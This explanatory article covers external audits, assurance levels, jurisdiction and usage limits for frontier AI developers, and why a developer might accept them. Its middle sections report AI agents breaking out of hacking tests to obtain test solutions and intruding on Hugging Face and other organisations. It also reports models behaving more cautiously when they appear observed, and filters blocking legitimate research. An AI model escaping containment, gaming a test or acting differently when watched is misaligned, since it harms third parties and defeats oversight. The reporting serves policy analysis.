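# External audit, jurisdiction and usage limits accepted by frontier AI developers

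## What audit, jurisdiction and usage limits mean for an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable today. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best known. These companies write most of their own safety rules, run most of the tests on their own models and usually decide for themselves when a model is ready for release.

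Three kinds of constraint can limit an AI developer's freedom. An external audit is an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. For example, an outside team might test an unreleased model, read the company's internal risk assessment and report whether the test results support it. Jurisdiction is a public authority's legal power to make rules for a developer, judge its conduct and enforce those rules and judgments, as when California's attorney general took OpenAI to court in November 2026. A usage limit is a rule in a contract, policy or licence that forbids some uses or users of a model, such as a term of service that bars customers from writing malware with it.

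Developers choose some of these constraints, while others bind them whether or not they agree. No public authority can enforce a voluntary commitment as such, but consumer law may still give it some force. For example, part of California's case is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

A developer can truthfully say that outsiders have tested its model even if nothing close to an audit has taken place. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write a working attack on a piece of software. Verification confirms that a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. An audit draws on both and also measures the company's practices against a standard.

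This scheme largely follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who use "evaluation" more broadly to cover the study of organisations as well as models. The paper appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Its estimates of cost and feasibility deserve some caution because they come from advocates of auditing.

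Developers describe outside testing in more modest terms. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes practice among its member companies. Outsiders may check the developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same safety claims, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The last of these adds more capacity than scrutiny. The developer also decides when to bring in the testers and how deep they go. The Forum explicitly excludes broader auditing from its account, and it concedes that without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare. A year later, there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko's September 2026 article in Scientific American, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

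A good result on a model test may partly reflect the presence of a tester. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though Krywko reports that the effects were small on average.

Brundage and colleagues give a different reason for going beyond model tests and judging the company as a whole. An auditor who assesses one part of a company correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may see only the safest. Someone may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage as part of a larger automated system. A company may also secure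 its public service well but give less protection to the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with more time and access can rule out more of these errors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access granted at the levels below it. They report "very high uncertainty" about the costs.

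| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor gets | What may still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Remote access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed models; abilities that take skill to draw out |
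| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; full safety cases (the company's structured arguments that a system is safe); samples of training logs; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
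| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on computing hardware; inspections at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The levels differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value, so a clean report can support at most a claim such as "we found no sign of this ability in three weeks of testing". At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and can catch negligence or selective reporting of favourable results, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. AAL-3 mostly drops that assumption and requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined cheating by a party with ample resources. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement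 between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

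The minimum standard is low. Fortune describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside testing that AI labs already use, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not count such work as an audit. The leading companies are expected to meet AAL-2, which is more demanding and involves months of work and staff interviews. The interviews may matter more than the documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily" and that one with a million documents gets no further than one with none.

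### Three powers within jurisdiction

Jurisdiction combines the powers to make rules, judge and enforce, which different bodies often hold. In the California case, the legislature wrote the Unfair Competition Law, Attorney General Rob Bonta invoked it, and only the court can decide whether OpenAI broke it. If the court ordered an injunction or a fine, that order would then need enforcing.

A country can have one of the three powers over a foreign company without having the others. Its parliament can pass a law covering the company, but collecting a fine is much harder if the company has no office, staff or bank account in the country. Collection usually requires help from a foreign court or a credible threat to shut the company out of the market.

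Developers most commonly come under another country's law by selling there. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that place AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a San Francisco company that offers its model to customers in Paris must comply. The company can avoid future duties by leaving the EU market, but it would lose its customers there.

A developer has no such way to avoid a country's jurisdiction when its models cause harm there. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If that is true, the harm happened in Australia even though the company that ran the test is American. States commonly claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that causes harm at home. Whether Australia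 could collect a penalty would depend on what OpenAI owns there and how far American courts would cooperate.

### The forms a usage limit can take

A contract term binds a particular customer, and either side can go to court over it. A published usage policy covers everyone who uses the service. The developer writes it, can usually change it alone, and enforces it mostly by suspending accounts. A technical refusal carries out such a rule by having the model, or a filter around it, decline the request. Refusals work immediately and at scale, but they are cruder than written rules because software has to infer the user's intent.

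In July 2026, an AI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company's investigators gave records of the attack to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone launching one. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, and ran it on its own machines.

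Open weights are model parameters published for download. Once they are published, the developer can no longer supervise their use. A licence may still forbid certain uses, and the developer may sue a violator it discovers. But it has no account to suspend, and users can remove the model's built-in refusals. Hugging Face added that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It does mean that the same limit can stop a law-abiding user while leaving an attacker with other options.

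### Who enforces, who withdraws and who sees

Three questions make constraints as different as an audit contract and a statute comparable.

If only the developer can enforce a limit, as with most usage policies, the limit restrains customers far more than it restrains the company. When the limit is in a signed contract, the other party can sue the developer for breaking it. A regulator or an attorney general can sue over a limit set by statute, and sometimes the people harmed can too.

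These limits differ in who can withdraw them. A developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract or change its own policy overnight, but only a legislature can repeal a law. Technical refusals are the easiest to withdraw because the developer can switch them off, as developers routinely do for testing. A developer can put stricter licence terms on its next open-weight model, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

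An evaluator may report its results to the company alone, to a government or to the public. Even a public report may be incomplete if the developer holds a redaction right, the contractual power to remove specified information before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports at AAL-3. A developer may also tell the public less than it tells a government. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, which were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim.

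### The test incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 did more than any other event to make these questions urgent. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, reporting unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

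On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test's solutions. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test. The company says its security team noticed the activity internally, but the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates that detection to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion publicly.

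One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit limited to products headed for market would not have covered it. Brundage and colleagues had described this portfolio problem six months earlier. An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the prototype too, because such an audit covers a single system and provides little information about what else the company runs internally.

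Other disclosures followed quickly. On 30 July Anthropic reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 4 August two independent testers disclosed further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of the testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, had run a single hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's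 GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters off.

The AISI case complicates the argument for outside audit because outsiders were running the test that went wrong. Auditors need to test a model without its safeguards to learn the worst it can do, and they can switch off its filters even at AAL-1. Deeper access therefore gives more people access to more dangerous configurations, so the auditor's containment has to be as good as the developer's.

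OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released an outside investigation the same day, though OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

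Within three weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing embedded evaluators at frontier companies, where these outsiders would assess the developer's models and practices from within. California sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic's three cases and the AISI count give that reply some support, but they do not explain why OpenAI failed to act on the warnings it had before July.

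## Why a developer might accept limits

No law required Anthropic to propose embedded evaluators in September 2026. Outside inspection takes money and time, and the inspectors may find something embarrassing. A developer might still want inspection because it may make people readier to accept the developer's power, or because it may lead customers and governments to believe the developer's safety claims. The developer may also hope to avoid larger expenses later, such as those from a lawsuit or a model recall.

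These motives require different limits. A friendly reviewer is enough for a company that only wants to look responsible, but a company that wants to be believed needs a reviewer who could seriously damage it.

### Legitimacy

Researchers who study organisations usually define legitimacy as the sociologist Mark Suchman did in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), as a generalised perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some society. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people think of an organisation, whether or not they are right. Suchman pointed out that an organisation can depart far from its society's norms and stay legitimate because nobody notices. A developer could therefore gain legitimacy from an audit that missed its faults.

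Suchman described several grounds for legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a programmer approves of Anthropic because Claude saves her hours of work. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the organisation is doing the right thing in the right way. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people take an arrangement for granted, as most bank customers do with bank audits. Audits and court oversight matter most for moral legitimacy because, unlike a better chatbot, they address the complaint that a private company decides alone whether to release a dangerous model.

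Suchman wrote that after a scandal, an organisation can try to repair its legitimacy by appointing monitors or inviting regulation, which works like posting a bond against a repeat. OpenAI's use of METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in fits his description, although a review of one week in July offers little assurance about the rest of the year.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that powerful states can benefit from restraint. A state that comes out of a major war far stronger than everyone else can dominate the others, withdraw from their affairs, or offer them a bargain in which it joins institutions that limit how it uses its power and give weaker states a say. In return, the weaker states stop resisting and accept an order that still favours the leader. The leader gives up some immediate gains, but it spends less on threats and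 enforcement, and the order may outlast its superiority. Ikenberry thought the best time to strike this bargain was early, while the leader had the most to offer.

A state strong enough to dominate others is also strong enough to abandon the limits it has accepted. Ikenberry answered that democracies debate policy in the open, so other states can see a change coming, and that institutions become harder to leave as governments and firms build their plans around them.

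An AI developer can offer governments, customers and the public a similar bargain. People who accept its power should fight it less, so it can spend less on lobbying and litigation. Ikenberry's two safeguards are much weaker here, though. Developers make their decisions in private, so outsiders cannot see a reversal coming unless an auditor or a court gives them access to those decisions. A developer can also let an audit contract lapse before anyone depends on it.

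*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, applies similar reasoning to a future state-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Intelsat was the international organisation through which the United States and its partners built and owned a global system of communications satellites from 1964. The United States began with a majority of the votes, and its partners put in money in return for part-ownership and some influence over decisions. Forethought's researchers argue that the United States could offer allies similar terms in an AGI project, and that both sides would do better than if it acted alone. The allies would share in the benefits and have less reason to build a competitor.

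The Intelsat model goes further than anything the leading developers have offered because it gives outsiders votes, whereas an auditor can report a problem but cannot overrule the company. Intelsat's partners also had bargaining power, since a satellite network is worth little without foreign telephone companies to connect to. Most people affected by an AI model have no comparable bargaining power. Only governments and very large customers have it, so a developer following Ikenberry's logic would negotiate with them first and might never negotiate with anyone else.

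### Credible commitment

A developer that wants governments or customers to rely on its promises has to give them a reason to think it will keep those promises. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom. One of his examples was a company's right to be sued, which he called "the power to make a promise". A bank is more willing to lend to a company that it can take to court. By the same reasoning, a developer gains by accepting a court's jurisdiction, because its customers can then rely on what it has signed.

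In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can gain credibility. It can sink costs by spending money upfront that it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war because they then find it hard to retreat.

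A developer sinks costs when it pays an auditor's fee. It ties its hands when it signs a contract that the other party can enforce, or makes a public pledge that it would lose staff and customers by breaking. Just as a government that ties its hands can end up in a war it didn't want, a developer can end up bound by a mistaken rule that it can no longer change.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies these ideas to AI and adds two kinds of cost. A developer incurs instalment costs over time, as with continuous monitoring. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them through its later conduct, as with money spent on making models easier to interpret. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until after a competitor had released a similar product, which the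 paper treats as a costly signal of restraint. The paper also warns that audiences may miss a signal. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's dangers in 2023, but the rush that ChatGPT had set off among OpenAI's competitors received far more attention.

Even a signal that requires real sacrifice may leave outsiders with nothing to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an earlier paper by Brundage and dozens of co-authors, urged developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count against them. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify, but "No customer had access to this model before we switched on its filters" is verifiable if someone outside can inspect the records. The paper recommends ten mechanisms for checking such claims, including third-party audits, shared incident reports, tamper-resistant logs and better measurement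 of computing power.

### When accepting an audit is informative

A simple calculation shows when an audit can separate a safe developer from an unsafe one. Suppose any developer that accepts an audit gains public trust worth 80 and pays 20 for the audit, while one that declines gets nothing. An unsafe developer loses a further 200 if the auditor finds and publishes its faults, which happens with probability *p*.

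A safe developer gains 80 − 20 = 60 and always accepts. An unsafe developer expects 80 − 20 − 200*p*, so it declines only if *p* exceeds (80 − 20)/200 = 0.3.

| Chance of exposure | Safe developer's gain from accepting | Unsafe developer's expected gain from accepting | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 − 100 = −40 | Only the safe developer |
| 0.3 | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 | The safe developer; the unsafe one is indifferent |
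| 0.15 | 60 | 60 − 30 = 30 | Both |

At 0.5, accepting an audit shows that a developer is safe. At 0.15, both kinds accept and acceptance tells the public nothing.

Contract terms can move an audit from the top row to the bottom row. Suppose the auditor finds an unsafe developer's faults half the time, and the developer uses a redaction right to suppress 70% of those findings. The chance of exposure falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The auditor's skill and fee are unchanged, but a developer's willingness to undergo the audit is no longer evidence that it is safe.

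If there were no chance of exposure, safe and unsafe developers would both pay up to 80 for the public's trust, so no fee would deter only the unsafe developer. At an exposure chance of 0.15, a fee above 50 would deter the unsafe developer, but it would also cut the safe developer's gain to less than half of what it is at the original fee.

The example assumes that an auditor never wrongly faults a safe developer. If the auditor did so with probability *f*, the safe developer would expect 60 − 200*f*, and it too would refuse if *f* exceeded 0.3. This matters in AI because testers lack agreed standards and may mistake a model's odd behaviour in an artificial test for a real danger. The example also lets an exposed developer keep the 80 it has already gained. If it lost the 80 as well, the threshold would fall to 60/280, or about 0.21.

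Another assumption is that the public fully trusts every developer that accepts limits. A more sceptical public would adjust its trust to the share of accepting developers it thought were safe. If half of all developers were safe and the chance of exposure were 0.15, trust would settle at 50, and three in five unsafe developers would still accept.

Finally, the public has to know roughly what *p* is. That is hard to judge if the contract between auditor and developer is secret, so a developer that wants credit for an audit has good reason to publish the terms.

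### What limits might save

Accepting limits to gain credibility is worthwhile for a developer only if the credibility benefits it. Supporters of limits claim four kinds of saving, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Accepting limits may let a developer avoid or delay regulation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of industrial pollution. In their model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether organising to seek a law is worth the effort. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. Firms can prevent this by cleaning up just enough that citizens no longer find organising worthwhile. They do so only if the threat of legislation is believable, and a small clean-up is enough where citizens find it hard to organise.

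The model fits AI less well than it fits factories. Citizens can measure a factory's emissions, but they cannot see how well a developer contains the AI systems it is testing, so voluntary safeguards can reassure them only if someone independent checks them. One company's good conduct may also do little to prevent regulation. Anthropic told investors that an incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer could therefore bear the burden of limiting itself and still face a law provoked by a careless rival.

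Supporters also expect cheaper capital and insurance, because lenders and insurers charge extra for risks they cannot assess. Anthropic's disclosures give this limited support. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the "capacity or expertise" of the entire insurance industry, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An audit could supply some of the missing expertise, but it cannot increase the losses the industry is able to cover.

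The case that accepting limits makes capital cheaper is no stronger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026 and that they opened 34 per cent higher. Anthropic's safety commitments plainly did not put investors off. But its revenue had also multiplied within a year, and there is no otherwise identical company without those commitments to compare it with.

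A reputation for safety might help a developer sell its products and hire staff. Hospitals and banks have to justify their choice of supplier to their regulators, and an independent report helps them do so. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. That growth is consistent with customers rewarding caution, but they seem to buy mostly for capability. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers who cared mainly about a company's long safety record would have less reason to move so quickly to its newest models.

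Hiring plays a small part in these arguments, but it may deserve more weight. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. Losing a few dozen researchers who no longer trusted the company would be expensive. It is unknown how many employees joined because of its safety commitments.

Limits save a developer money most directly by reducing accidents. Some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after release, and Anthropic warned that it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. An auditor who finds the problem before release spares the company that expense, and customers lose nothing because they have not yet built on the model.

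But the developer bears only part of an accident's cost. Hugging Face, for instance, had to investigate an intrusion that began in someone else's test. The developer bears an even smaller share of the worst accidents, because nobody can collect more from a company than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A company that could cause a trillion dollars of harm but pay for only a tenth of it has too little reason to prevent it. The savings from fewer accidents can therefore justify some voluntary auditing, but less than the public would want.

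### What Anthropic told investors its commitments cost

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. American law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose what could damage the investment, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important, so lawyers list remote dangers alongside likely ones. Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's. A danger's inclusion is weak evidence that it will happen and better evidence that Anthropic feared investors might later accuse it of hiding that danger.

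Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its safety work "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer restrictions, as quoted by Yeni Şafak. According to EconoTimes, the company also disclosed there that it had already delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights.

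For a company of Anthropic's size, the audit fee hardly matters, and the expensive limits are those that delay training or release. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderate-assurance audit at about $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month, so a delay that lost it even one per cent of a month's sales would cost $56 million. A one-month delay could also use up a quarter of closed models' lead over open ones, which Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates at only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak.

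Anthropic has also delayed releases. Dario Amodei gave one example in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to selected partners for defensive work. Amodei thought the company had probably given up a significant part of its lead, which was several months.

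He also described the customers Anthropic loses because of its biological safeguards. The company wants its filters to catch almost every attempt to build a weapon, so they also block a good deal of legitimate research. Competitors advertise their more permissive models to the biologists Anthropic turns away. Anthropic also loses business by refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection.

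Anthropic also warned, in the filing quoted by CNA, that its public positions on AI safety could expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This conflicts with the hope that cooperative companies will get lighter regulation, because a government that dislikes a company's politics may treat it worse because of the limits it has accepted.

The risk to trade secrets is harder to estimate. An auditor who sees a developer's training data and methods could leak them to a competitor, by accident or for money. Giving more people access also gives hackers more accounts to attack. CBS News reports that Anthropic already counts insiders with access to its systems among its security risks. Embedded evaluators would also be insiders. Confidentiality contracts reduce the danger, but they also restrict what the evaluator can tell the public.

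Amodei had reason to make the sacrifices sound large, because he was answering a critic who doubted Anthropic's sincerity. The prospectus was for potential investors, and Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) that it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The training delay is the strongest evidence because Anthropic disclosed it to investors, the audience least likely to welcome it. But the delay protected the weights, the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic might have done the same even with no interest in public safety.

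### Rivals who refuse

If safety measures slow one developer and its rivals refuse them, the least careful company may take the lead. The public would then get the same dangerous technology from a less careful developer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes an international version of this argument, saying that Western AI firms are diverting engineers and capital into compliance while China's state-backed companies face no comparable burden at home. ITIF is writing about foreign laws that American companies cannot refuse, so its argument applies only indirectly to voluntary limits.

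Amodei's reply is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a frontier developer can show that safeguards are compatible with commercial success and so put pressure on competitors to adopt them. He told Calvin that this works much better when the company setting the example is among the leaders. In the CSET researchers' first Claude example, Anthropic held its model back and the rest of the industry sped up anyway, which shows the weakness of only setting an example.

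Amodei's reasoning also makes it hard to say what Anthropic would refuse to do to compete. If safety depends on the company staying in front, then almost anything that keeps it there counts as a safety measure, including spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's computing deals and its heavy use of Claude to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business.

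A better reply is for a developer to accept limits that would set it back competitively only if its rivals accept them too. That appears to be Anthropic's position on slowing down. It will admit embedded evaluators whether or not others do, but according to thezvi, the prospectus treats any slowing of the frontier as something for the whole industry. This division makes sense because a company loses little ground to competitors by letting an evaluator watch training without stopping it, so one company can go first. A company that paused would lose much more ground, and few would do so without assurance that others would follow.

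Audits could supply that assurance, since companies that agree to slow down need a way to check on each other. But they could also make things worse. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. A team that learns it is narrowly behind is strongly tempted to skip precautions. A public audit report should therefore describe a developer's safeguards in detail but be careful about revealing how close the developer is to its next breakthrough.

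### Rules that burden small firms

When a large company asks for regulation, small competitors have reason to worry. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A fixed compliance cost is an easy way for large companies to gain an advantage. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A $1 million audit would take about 0.006 per cent of that, but a tenth of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million.

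Rules can avoid this by applying only to the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues would require the more demanding AAL-2 audit only of companies at or very near the frontier, which already spend enormous sums on computing. A small firm that builds an application on another company's model would be exempt. That exemption depends mostly on the threshold. If lawmakers never revise it, ordinary firms will eventually cross it as the technology becomes cheaper.

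Large developers can also benefit from rules that are too weak. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin complained that it would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

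Some positions taken by Anthropic and Amodei are hard to explain as attempts to escape oversight. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, and by Amodei's account argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when regulation was unpopular. In June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block the release of models. These positions fit better with a wish to be overseen on terms that Anthropic helped to write. Whatever the motive, critics can ask whether a proposed rule would bind its sponsor, who could enforce it, and whether it would cancel a stricter rule that already exists.

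### Promises that a developer can withdraw

Anthropic's record gives the most telling example of a voluntary promise that did not last. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), introduced in September 2023, set conditions on the company's growth. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, match its safeguards to the results, and pause if the models' abilities exceeded its capacity to protect against them. Other leading developers followed with their own policies.

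Anthropic first dropped a smaller commitment, made in 2023, to define each level of danger and its warning signs before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without having defined the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history did not flag the dropped commitment, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic also said that its current policy defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level.

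Anthropic next dropped its pledge to pause, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change matters because the pledge was supposed to hold under that kind of pressure. A company with a comfortable lead has time to let its safeguards catch up, so the temptation to go on without them is strongest when a rival is close.

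Anthropic's new policy replaced the promise to pause with sections on regular risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and review by outsiders. These give outside critics useful information about what the company is doing, and a company is more likely to keep a promise to publish than a promise to stop. But a report that finds an unacceptable risk no longer obliges Anthropic to pause. The policy also kept changing, and *Version 3.4* (2026) was in force by 8 July.

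Amodei told Calvin that the changes were necessary for flexibility. This is partly right, because Anthropic wrote the first policy when it knew much less about the models it would build, and following an outdated test to the letter makes nobody safer. Fearon's leaders faced the same choice, since a commitment they cannot escape will sometimes hold them to a mistake. But a company can allow for error without keeping the decision entirely to itself. It could promise to change the rule only after a notice period or with an outside body's consent, and to publish its reasons.

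Defenders of voluntary promises also say that companies keep them because breaking one in public would damage their reputation. The events of 2026 suggest that the damage can be small. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it sold shares to the public in an offering that commentators had expected to value it at more than $1 trillion. It may have lost some staff or goodwill, and nobody can say what it would have been worth had it kept the pledge. But if there was a penalty, it was too small to deter the company, so the pledge was not a credible commitment, meaning one that a company would lose more by breaking than by keeping.

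Anthropic's corporate structure offers only partial protection. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its stated purpose and the interests of those it affects alongside its shareholders' profits. But the Los Angeles Times columnist who examined the prospectus concluded that outside shareholders would have no voice in how the company is run. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million in a listed company's shares sue over how its directors weigh its purpose, but gives those directors wide discretion.

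Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. But according to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so it is mainly up to the founders to uphold the purpose that is supposed to restrain them.

A developer that wants people to believe its next promise can put it in a contract or support a statute, so that its founders cannot withdraw it on their own. A statute also binds competitors, which weakens the excuse that rivals are racing ahead. Anthropic asked for such legislation in the same year that it loosened its own policy. The two decisions are consistent if the company believed that only a rule covering every developer could last. In that case, its voluntary pledge to pause always depended on what its rivals did, and Anthropic should have said so in 2023.

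## What accepting limits achieved outside AI

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. English kings, American chemical makers, nuclear operators and Indian factories have worked under some form of outside check, and researchers have measured the effects, which range from a transformation of public finance to no improvement.

### The English Crown's debts after 1688

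In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. A year later, he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and repaid nothing until 1628. Lenders had little hope of winning in court, because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William III and Mary II. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the settlement that followed made the Crown's promises believable. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also gained the right to audit his spending. From 1694 the government borrowed through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop its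 own payments if the government had missed an interest payment. A king who cheated his lenders would therefore have had trouble borrowing again.

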